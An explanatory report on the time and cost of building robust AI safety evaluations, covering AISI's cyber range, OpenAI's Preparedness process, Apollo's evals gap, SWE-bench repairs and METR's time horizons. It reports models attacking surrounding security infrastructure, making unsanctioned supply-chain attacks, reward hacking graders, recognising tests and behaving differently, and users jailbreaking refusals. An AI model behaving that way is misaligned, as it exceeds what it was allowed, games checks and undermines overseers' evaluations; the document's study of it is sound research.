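# How long robust AI safety evaluations take to build, and what happens when policy underestimates it

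## Safety evaluations and the decisions that wait for them

A safety evaluation, or "eval", is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. AI companies run evals on their new models, usually before release, and government institutes and a few independent organisations run them too. Since 2023 several companies have adopted policies that require them to add protections or hold a model back if a result is worrying enough, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety. Companies and governments often adopt such rules before the necessary tests exist.

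### One test and its vocabulary

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, calls its hardest hacking test Zero Energy. It is a cyber range, which in AISI's usage means a simulated computer network, built by experts, on which a model can attempt a whole attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network imitates that of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. A model starts on one computer with a connection to the network and no password. It is told only to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled password of their main administrator account. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in.

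In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal of a UK cyberattack test in all 12 attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that, of two older models, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time.

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The result of 12 out of 12 therefore shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a small, fairly well-hardened network that no person is watching. It does not show whether the model could get past a competent security team, as the National Cyber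 Security Centre's Peter Haigh pointed out. AISI treats the result as a minimum, because the same models might get further with better tools or a bigger budget.

This example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. Cyberattack is the *risk domain*, an area of possible harm that needs its own tests. Other risk domains include biological weapons and automated AI research. The test is based on a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of who could cause a harm, how, and where an AI system would make the difference. Here, the threat model is roughly that an intruder who has reached a company's network but has no password leaves the rest to an AI agent. The agent is a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, settings or further training. Without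 it, a failed run may only mean that the testers equipped the model badly. Both Astra models solved every completed run, so the range has reached *saturation*, which means that models pass so much of it that the score no longer shows how capable they are, and only speed and cost still distinguish the two.

A *human baseline* is the measured performance of skilled people on the same tasks, and it helps testers interpret a model's score. With enough human timings, researchers can express a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. An *uplift study* compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. AISI did not use the Zero Energy range to measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the range results do not show how serious that danger is.

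### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Zero Energy tests a model's ability. Testers also want to know what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, and how well its protections work against harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes tests of all three on one model.

OpenAI tested Astra's ability on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and chained them into complete break-ins.

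To test tendency, OpenAI used honeypots, which are decoys that a model has no legitimate reason to touch. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of the assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. To test safeguards, OpenAI requested forbidden cyber help using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This test measured only the models' own refusals, not the additional filters and monitoring around them.

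These results do not substitute for one another. OpenAI placed Astra in its most dangerous category for cyber ability, but in the same document judged it fit for release because of its safeguards. Tendency is probably the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends so much on the situation the testers construct. Four weeks after OpenAI reported the clean honeypot result, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, so a planner who has budgeted for one test of tendency should expect to need several.

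### From a score to a decision

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, describes the resulting promises as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a given step if a model has a given ability.

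OpenAI's Astra model went through the whole sequence in public. OpenAI had first published its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. In early August 2026, Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced a pause on internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. By 1 September, OpenAI had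 concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

OpenAI based its August decision on "cannot rule out", before it had a firm answer, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues record that several developers did the same in 2025. This is a reasonable way to handle an unfinished test, but if testers can never rule anything out, every strong model will trip the threshold, and it will no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

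The episode is good evidence that a test result can delay a frontier model. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the tests, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and judged its own safeguards, and Axios reported what OpenAI told it. OpenAI also had most of its tests ready when Astra arrived, and its staff could replace one that had become unreliable with a new test built from 20 recent flaws. In many risk domains, nobody has both a mostly complete set of tests and the material to replace those that become unreliable.

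### Apollo Research's argument

*The Evals Gap*, published by Apollo Research in November 2024, is the best-known statement of the problem. Apollo, which builds and runs safety evaluations, uses the term *evals gap* for the shortfall between the evaluations that safety decisions need and those that exist. Its main worry was that policymakers and companies were overestimating how many good evaluations existed and underestimating how long new ones take to develop.

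Company policies and laws had tied major decisions to test results, which Apollo thought sound in principle. But some of the tests didn't exist yet. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for instance, refers to "high impact capabilities" that nobody had yet specified, so evaluators had to guess what to measure. The existing tests covered a small fraction of the ways harm could occur. Apollo called them spot checks and warned against treating them as a rigorous assessment of a whole domain.

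According to Apollo, building one suite of high-quality evaluations can take a small research team several months of full-time work, and serious unexpected problems can easily arise. Apollo gives the example of SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems that many people used as a rough indicator of whether AI could speed up AI research. A significant number of the problems later proved unsolvable or too vaguely worded, which made the published scores misleading. Repairing the benchmark required hiring many skilled engineers to check problems by hand.

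Once an evaluation suite is finished, testers still have to work out what its scores mean. Apollo got striking results when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview model, but found it hard to turn them into concrete advice for OpenAI. There were no clear thresholds, the evidence might not have been conclusive even with them, and nobody could be sure that the testers had drawn out everything the model could do. Apollo regards drawing out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, as an unsolved research problem, because testers have no principled measure of how hard they tried and no way to put an upper limit on what a model can do. It compares the situation to jailbreaks, where developers test a model's refusals extensively before release, yet users get past them in nearly every new model within hours or days.

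Apollo expected these problems to get worse without deliberate effort. More capable models can do more things, so there is more to test, and testing agents requires elaborate environments instead of the lists of questions that were once enough. As results start to delay products worth billions, companies also have more reason to challenge the tests, possibly in court. Apollo thought more people, time and money could close the gap, but predicted that decision-makers would not wait and would use whatever tests existed at the time.

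In the piece's case for funding, Apollo writes that running evaluations is often only a small fraction of the total effort and cost, "e.g. 10%". At 10%, someone who budgets only for running the tests has left out 90% of the cost.

Apollo based its argument on its own experience and on conversations with developers, government institutes and other evaluators. It notes in a footnote that its account of the shared view on coverage is an interpretation of those conversations, not the result of structured interviews. Apollo did not survey anyone about what policymakers believe and published no time records, and its figure of a tenth is an illustration, not a measurement. It also had a financial interest, because it builds evaluations and was calling for funding for those who build them. These limitations don't make the argument wrong. The estimate of "several months" came from people who had done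 the work, and it can be checked against individual projects.

Others had already said publicly that the tests were not ready. In *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, a TIME article published that March, Henshall (2024) quoted Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models can act autonomously: "The evals are not ready." A researcher on OpenAI's own testing team described the work as being at an early stage, and Elham Tabassi of the US AI Safety Institute said that the community did not have the answer to systematic evaluation. This complicates Apollo's picture of policymakers who overestimate the tests, since the technical staff plainly knew their limits. The optimism came from higher in government. In October 2023, President Biden had said that companies must share independent test results to "prove" that their systems posed no national security or safety risk, which no evaluation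 could do.

Henshall also reports that Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that governments should not base policy on such early science at all, because companies could use weak tests to justify carrying on. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, shared much of this worry but thought a flawed public testing plan was better than none, since outsiders can press a company to improve it. Her argument holds only if the plan improves before dangerous models arrive.

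### The state of the science since

Two large expert reviews returned to the subject in 2026. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues described an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs in tests before release and how it behaves in the world. This is different from the gap Apollo described. Bengio and colleagues find that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and that good scores are a poor guide to real use. In one study they cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than more reliable versions, but scored about as well on benchmarks. They also report that testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise a test and behave differently in it.

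In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the updated Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants. They call AI evaluation "an emerging science and immature field" and judge that current tests cannot yet rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. Their example of a model that recognises tests is Claude 4.6, which commented so often during Apollo's evaluation on apparently being tested that Apollo declined to treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

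The two reviews are not independent of each other or of Apollo. Yoshua Bengio had a leading role in both, an Apollo researcher was in the first review's writing group, and the second cites a 2024 Apollo publication when it describes the science as not fully mature. Still, the reviews represent a wide range of companies, governments and universities, and they strongly support Apollo's position on quality and coverage. Their chapters on evaluation do not estimate how long a good test takes to build, so that half of the argument has to rest on particular cases.

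### Working hours, calendar time and running time

People who discuss how long an evaluation takes may mean different things. *Working hours* are the total labour of everyone involved. *Calendar time* runs from the day a project starts to the day the test is ready, including waits for contractors, reviewers or security clearances. *Running time* is how long the finished test takes to produce results for one model.

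Zero Energy took far longer to build than to run. AISI took five calendar months to build it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Diario TI dates AISI's testing of the model to 10–13 November, just before its release. Twelve runs at the median length add up to about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, but they fit into four days because testers can run copies of a model at the same time. The five months of design, construction and review are much harder to shorten this way. None of these figures measures working hours.

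Four days is under 3% of five months, but that share isn't directly comparable with Apollo's figure of a tenth. Apollo was counting effort and cost, while the four days are calendar time and leave out whatever AISI spent on preparing the runs, reading the logs and writing up the findings, which it published on 1 December.

In a hypothetical case, four people working full-time would need four months, or about 2,500 working hours, to build a test if nothing went wrong. If running the finished test accounts for a tenth of the total effort, it adds roughly 280 hours. Doubling the team to eight would leave the working hours about the same and might cut the calendar time to two months, but the work might still be delayed if all eight have to wait for the same outside reviewer.

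The confusion does the most harm around the *testing window*, the days or weeks that testers have with a model before its release. A deadline of a few days can be realistic for a test that already exists and still works. But someone who plans a new test in another risk domain based on Zero Energy's 15 hours and $168 will underestimate the time needed by months. The new test may also stop being useful soon after it is built. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt.

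## Turning a risk into a working test

A new evaluation starts as a worry about some kind of harm and has to end as a set of tasks with a scoring method that testers trust. The builders write a threat model, pick the step in it where AI help would matter most, choose a format, write the tasks and the scoring, check every item, try the test on a person and fix any problems that appear. They often repeat the later steps. Few organisations publish what each step costs. The public prices come from different projects, so they give a rough idea of the expense, but adding them together wouldn't give the price of one test.

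### From a threat model to the step worth testing

Writing a threat model takes people who know how the harm would happen. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics and technical consultants did this for biological, chemical and cyber weapons by breaking each kind of attack into stages. A biological attack, for example, begins with planning, goes through a repeated cycle of designing, building and testing the agent, and ends with its release. The team then wrote 4,157 questions about what an attacker would need to know along the way.

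A model could help a little at every stage of an attack, but testing every stage properly would cost too much, so the test builders have to choose. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a method from Google DeepMind. They reviewed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drew up seven typical attack chains, including phishing and malware. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from an attacker. To find them, they used records of real break-ins and experts' estimates of how demanding each phase of past attacks was relative to the others.

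AI changes the danger most when it makes a difficult stage much easier. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, so a model that finds one in an afternoon matters far more than a model that saves an hour on an easy task. Li and colleagues weighted their cyber questions towards finding flaws and writing attacks that use them, because this is often the hardest part.

Rodriguez and colleagues concede that putting numbers on a bottleneck is subjective, and they had an unusually good archive to work from. Nobody has thousands of recorded bioweapon attempts to study, so in biology the choice rests much more on the judgement of a few specialists.

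Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, and they call the methods for anticipating misuse immature. A team without a threat model will probably test whatever is easiest to test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that cyber evaluations concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network after breaking in, although models showed significant potential there too. A low score on such an evaluation therefore doesn't show that a model lacks ability in the stages left out.

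### Choosing a format

Multiple-choice questions are the cheapest format. Li and colleagues put the cost of theirs at over $200,000, or about $50 a question. A model that does badly on them probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know all the facts and still be unable to combine them into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

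Even multiple-choice tests gave an experienced developer trouble. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) is an early account of the problems the company had testing its own models. MMLU, a popular exam covering 57 subjects, looked simple, but changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Some questions had wrong labels or no right answer.

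BBQ, a set of questions on social bias, took much more work to adopt. Anthropic spent months comparing it with similar tests before concluding that it measured bias well. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed an uninterrupted week to get it running. BBQ's developers had already spent about two person-years creating the test, spread across eight people and six months.

Ready-made collections didn't save Anthropic much work either. BIG-bench, a set of 204 evaluations by more than 450 authors, needed significant engineering just to install. It also ran too slowly, and its shortened version of BBQ had a bug, so Anthropic gave up on it. Many testers now use Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, which should spare them some of this engineering. It does less to shorten the months spent comparing tests to learn which one measures the right thing.

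Multi-step computer tasks, such as the Zero Energy range, come closer to what an attacker would do, but someone has to build the computer systems. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research group Epoch AI about the market for simulated software in which companies train their models. These simulations have a prompt, an environment and a grader, much like an agent evaluation. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most buyers want the simulations for training, so these prices are only a rough guide to what a safety tester would pay.

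For national security risks, Anthropic also tried expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand to see whether it gives dangerous help. The specialists defined the threats and questioned the model at length, with the aim of turning what they learned into repeatable tests. Anthropic found the process hard to standardise, which makes models difficult to compare. Some of the work needed people with security clearances, who might be unable to tell Anthropic's staff what they had found. A model could also create a legal risk by giving out controlled information during a session.

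### Writing the tasks and the scoring

METR used to buy tasks from the public, and its prices suggest where the effort goes. An early notice, *Bounty*, offered $20 for an idea that METR went on to develop and $200 for a full specification. A specification might cover what the task should test, what the agent has to work with, the exact prompt, the hard steps, how long a person would need and how to score the result, according to METR's *Specification*. METR's *Introduction* to the scheme offered far more for a finished, working task, at $300 for every hour a professional would take to complete it, or $2,400 for an eight-hour task. METR paid out over $100,000 and stopped taking submissions in November 2024.

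Barber and Denain heard similar prices, mostly $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. A safety tester has good reason to pay more, because a task will soon stop being a useful test if the seller also supplies it to AI companies for training.

These prices keep test suites small. A co-author of METR's time-horizon study said in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the margin of error acceptable, because good tasks are expensive to create from scratch.

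Someone also has to decide what counts as success and write a program that recognises it. The UK Government's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which applies to evaluations that outside developers submit, requires fully automatic scoring. Automatic scoring is easy when the goal is to recover a password, but hard when the answer is a page of biology. OpenAI wrote its long-form questions on biological threats and their detailed scoring guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI then had a model grade the answers, compared its marks with those of a trusted biosecurity expert, and revised the guide and the grader in response.

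A bad scoring method can go unnoticed because it still produces a number. When Anthropic first ran BBQ, some of its models scored 0, meaning no bias, and the team was optimistic. But those models weren't answering the questions at all, which came to light after one of BBQ's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked.

Agents can also reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. One founder told them that checking for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

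### Checking and piloting

Li and colleagues had at least two experts from different organisations check every question. For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a much smaller test of how safely AI agents behave under attack, three experts each reviewed all 155 cases, and one of them flagged 25.

Human reviewers also need to be checked. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a safety evaluation of mental-health conversations, the largest requirement was 218 hours of human work, which included training the reviewers and measuring how well they agreed. One of the seven reviewers got worse between the two practice rounds, and the researchers dropped that person.

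After that, somebody should attempt the task. METR's *Quality Assurance* guide warns that a first version often has bugs, such as a missing file that makes the task impossible or a loophole that lets the agent cheat. METR therefore wanted a skilled person who had not written the task and knew nothing about the solution to try it with the same resources as an agent. Such a pilot takes as long as the task does. For very long tasks, METR accepted a shortened version in which the tester reads the instructions, looks through the files, sketches an approach and may get hints. This saves days of work but can miss a fault that only appears near the end.

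### SWE-bench and its repairs

SWE-bench, the set of 2,294 programming problems that Apollo used as a warning, is probably the best-documented case of unplanned repair work. Its builders assembled it in 2023 from problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and the projects' developers had since fixed. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs the projects' own automatic tests to check whether the model solved the problem without breaking anything else. This was an easy way to get thousands of realistic tasks with automatic scoring, but the developers had written those tests to check one particular fix, not to judge every reasonable answer.

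OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well models work on their own, and found that some of the tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect. To pass, a solution has to display a warning in the exact words the developers settled on in a discussion the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the repair. The company's engineers first labelled 50 problems themselves to make an entrance test for reviewers. Then 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three people assigned to each. OpenAI discarded a problem if any of its three reviewers found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the 1,699. Reviewers' most common complaint, which applied to 61.1% of the problems, was that the tests might reject a correct solution. OpenAI admits that the strict rule probably removed some good problems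 too. It does not say how long the work took, but if each review took 20 minutes on average, the reviews would have taken about 1,700 hours in total.

OpenAI released 500 of the surviving problems in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had a somewhat easier mix of problems, but scores also rose within each level of difficulty, so the original had been understating what models could do. In a safety test, understating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overstating them.

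Eighteen months later, progress on the test had slowed, with the best score at 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), all of which had passed the earlier review. In one case, the tests call a function by a name that the problem description never mentions. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

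Those 82 problems make up 16% of the 500, and OpenAI had audited only the ones its model struggled with. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that roughly 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. Either error rate hardly matters while models score 30%, but once they score 80%, many of the problems they still fail may be invalid.

Other researchers found that the same set also had the opposite fault, with tests too weak to detect wrong answers. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the grader runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the program. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), agents could pass 5.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the problem. Those tasks inflated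 scores by only 2.3%, which was enough to change 40.9% of the leaderboard.

The models' training data also contained some of the answers. SWE-bench comes from public code, which many companies use for training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

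OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the whole set was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Models had reached 80.3% on the same 731 tasks, so they must have been passing many of the broken ones.

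Fault rates can be much lower than this. The quality audit in *SWEPatchTest* (2026) kept only 461 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but 110 of the 113 in another coding benchmark, DeepSWE. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, instead of collecting them from work done for other purposes. That would remove the main source of faulty tasks, but it would also give up most of the saving that made SWE-bench attractive.

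### METR's revision of its own tasks

Purpose-written tasks need repairs too. In January 2026 METR revised the 170-task suite behind its time-horizon estimates, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. It usually removed or changed a task because the description was confusing, the task allowed reward hacking or the scoring contained an error. For 13 of the 53 changed tasks, METR corrected only its estimate of how long a person would need. Excluding those 13, it removed or changed 55 of the original 170 tasks, nearly a third, after publishing results based on them.

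The 73 new tasks came from HCAST, a collection that METR also used for the first version of the suite in March 2025. These 73 were not in that version and passed the quality checks only later. METR needed them because it was running out of tasks that were hard for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31.

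Among the larger changes, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old margins of error, which were wide. But if a company had set a capability threshold at three hours, the revision alone would have put GPT-5 over it.

### What each risk domain adds to the cost

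In autonomous software work, the materials are cheap and a program can often do the scoring, so most of the money goes on skilled people's time. That cost rises as models improve, because it takes longer tasks to challenge them. At METR's old rate, a task that takes a professional a 40-hour week would cost $12,000.

Cybersecurity tests also need flaws for the model to find. In 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues could still use 50 private challenges from an outside firm, Pattern Labs, and the Gemini model they tested solved only 11. Today's models need much harder material. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a "hard mode" of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. He says that doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws on the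 exploit market. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the rival bidders.

At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. OpenAI used 20 flaws in its replacement for ExploitBench, but those were already public, so they were far cheaper and later models may be trained on them. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save money, but the model would presumably be probing software that other people depend on.

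Expertise is the scarce resource for biological tests. Much of what makes an experiment work is practical knowledge that people pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down, so a good question has to come from someone who has done the work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) introduces one such test, TroubleshootingBench, which measures whether a model can work out why an experiment has gone wrong. Experts submitted more than 100 laboratory protocols for it, and only 52 made the final set. OpenAI also needed 12 people with PhDs to provide a human baseline.

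The builders of a biological test must also avoid publishing a guide for attackers. Li and colleagues immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then reviewed every biology and chemistry question, but not the cybersecurity questions, solely for sensitive content. The team removed 122 biology questions. Outside lawyers also checked the question set against American export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

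Because of these precautions, the published questions test knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind, or a component of it, and leave out the most hazardous material. Other testers still reuse them because they are available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the biology questions to three threats: easier access for novices, stronger help for capable attackers and the development of new agents. One set of multiple-choice questions cannot show which of the three a model would make worse. A private test can include more sensitive material, but few outsiders can check it for the kind of faults that reviewers kept finding in SWE-bench.

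## Finding out what a score means by testing people

To interpret a model's score, even on a faultless test, evaluators have to measure how well people do on the same test. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 60% of a set of failed virology experiments. If specialists manage 30%, the model could stand in for an adviser whom an attacker would otherwise struggle to find. If second-year students manage 90%, the model probably adds little to the danger.

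The two main ways to interpret a score by testing people are human baselines and uplift studies. A baseline suits threat models in which an AI would work alone, such as automated AI research, because the worry is that the model could replace a skilled person. Many fears about biological weapons involve a novice who gets advice from a model, and an uplift study comes closer to that situation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part in a baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and how much time they had. A developer without a baseline should explain why one would be uninformative or infeasible, for instance because of cost, legal limits or safety risks.

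### How METR times people

METR's time horizons depend entirely on human timings. For its first suite, which drew on three sets of tasks, METR collected these timings from more than 800 attempts that took people 2,529 hours in total (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*).

| Task set | Tasks used | Time a person needs | Who attempted them | How METR used the attempts |
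|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside professionals | Averaged 286 successful times from about 460 attempts |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Outside professionals | Fixed the time at 8 hours and used the average score as the pass mark |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | Averaged the successful times, from 236 of 249 attempts |

The outside professionals worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and had about five years' experience on average. On the HCAST tasks, they used the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. METR threw out failed attempts and those that broke the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools.

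When several people succeeded, METR took the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. For two people, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs one hour and the other needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

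*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1 would have a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Only the ratio of *t* to *h* matters, so if all the human times are twice as long as they should be, the model's time horizon will be twice as long too.

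### How far to trust the human times

METR dropped failed attempts partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or be interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. But on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If only the quickest people finish a hard task, their average time makes the task look shorter than it is, and the model's horizon comes out too low.

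Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human participants, using the same method as for the models. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think the incentives made this figure artificially low. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* cites participants' freedom to drop tasks and a cut-off at around eight hours as reasons to distrust the baselines.

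*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's data to see how much this matters. Taking failed attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' estimated doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better for following a trend than for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold of a particular number of hours.

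The choice of people can matter even more. On a small set of real problems from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who knows the project well might need only a few minutes.

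In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This is a fair objection to reading much into any single horizon, especially for the long tasks, where few people succeed. A larger and more varied group would help, but METR would have to pay them for every hour they worked.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

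METR has no measured human completion times for most of its longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised January 2026 suite, only 5 had measured times, one fewer than in the original suite. For the rest, METR used estimates, some from experts and some from people who had tried a task during quality checks. Those 31 tasks matter most for judging the strongest models, which can do nearly all the short ones.

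### The price of timing longer tasks

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein estimated that the HCAST baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Creating the tasks was still more expensive and difficult. Rein expected this to change if tasks grew to weeks or months of work.

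Lawrence Chan, another of the time-horizon paper's authors, made a rough estimate in 2026 for a suite that would challenge newer models. It assumes 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two human baselines per task:

50 tasks × 32 hours × 2 people = 3,200 hours

Chan thought this could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task development. METR paid experienced developers $150 an hour in a separate study. At that rate, if every attempt succeeded, wages for the 3,200 hours would be $480,000, less than half of Chan's figure. If half the attempts failed after the full 32 hours, getting 100 successful times would take 6,400 hours and $960,000 in wages. Bonuses, recruitment and the review of recordings would then take the total past $1 million.

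The calendar time depends on how many specialists are available. Suppose a tester finds 20 people who can each work 20 hours a week. Together they supply 400 hours a week, so 3,200 hours of work takes 8 weeks. If half of all attempts fail and the tester needs 100 successes, the work takes 16 weeks.

Assuming that half the attempts fail is not especially pessimistic, because METR got usable times from about 62% of its HCAST attempts and from a smaller share of the long ones. Some people would give up well before 32 hours, which would save time, but the 8 or 16 weeks don't include finding the specialists, checking their skills or reviewing their work. METR would also have to drop the eight-hour limit it used for most of its earlier baselines.

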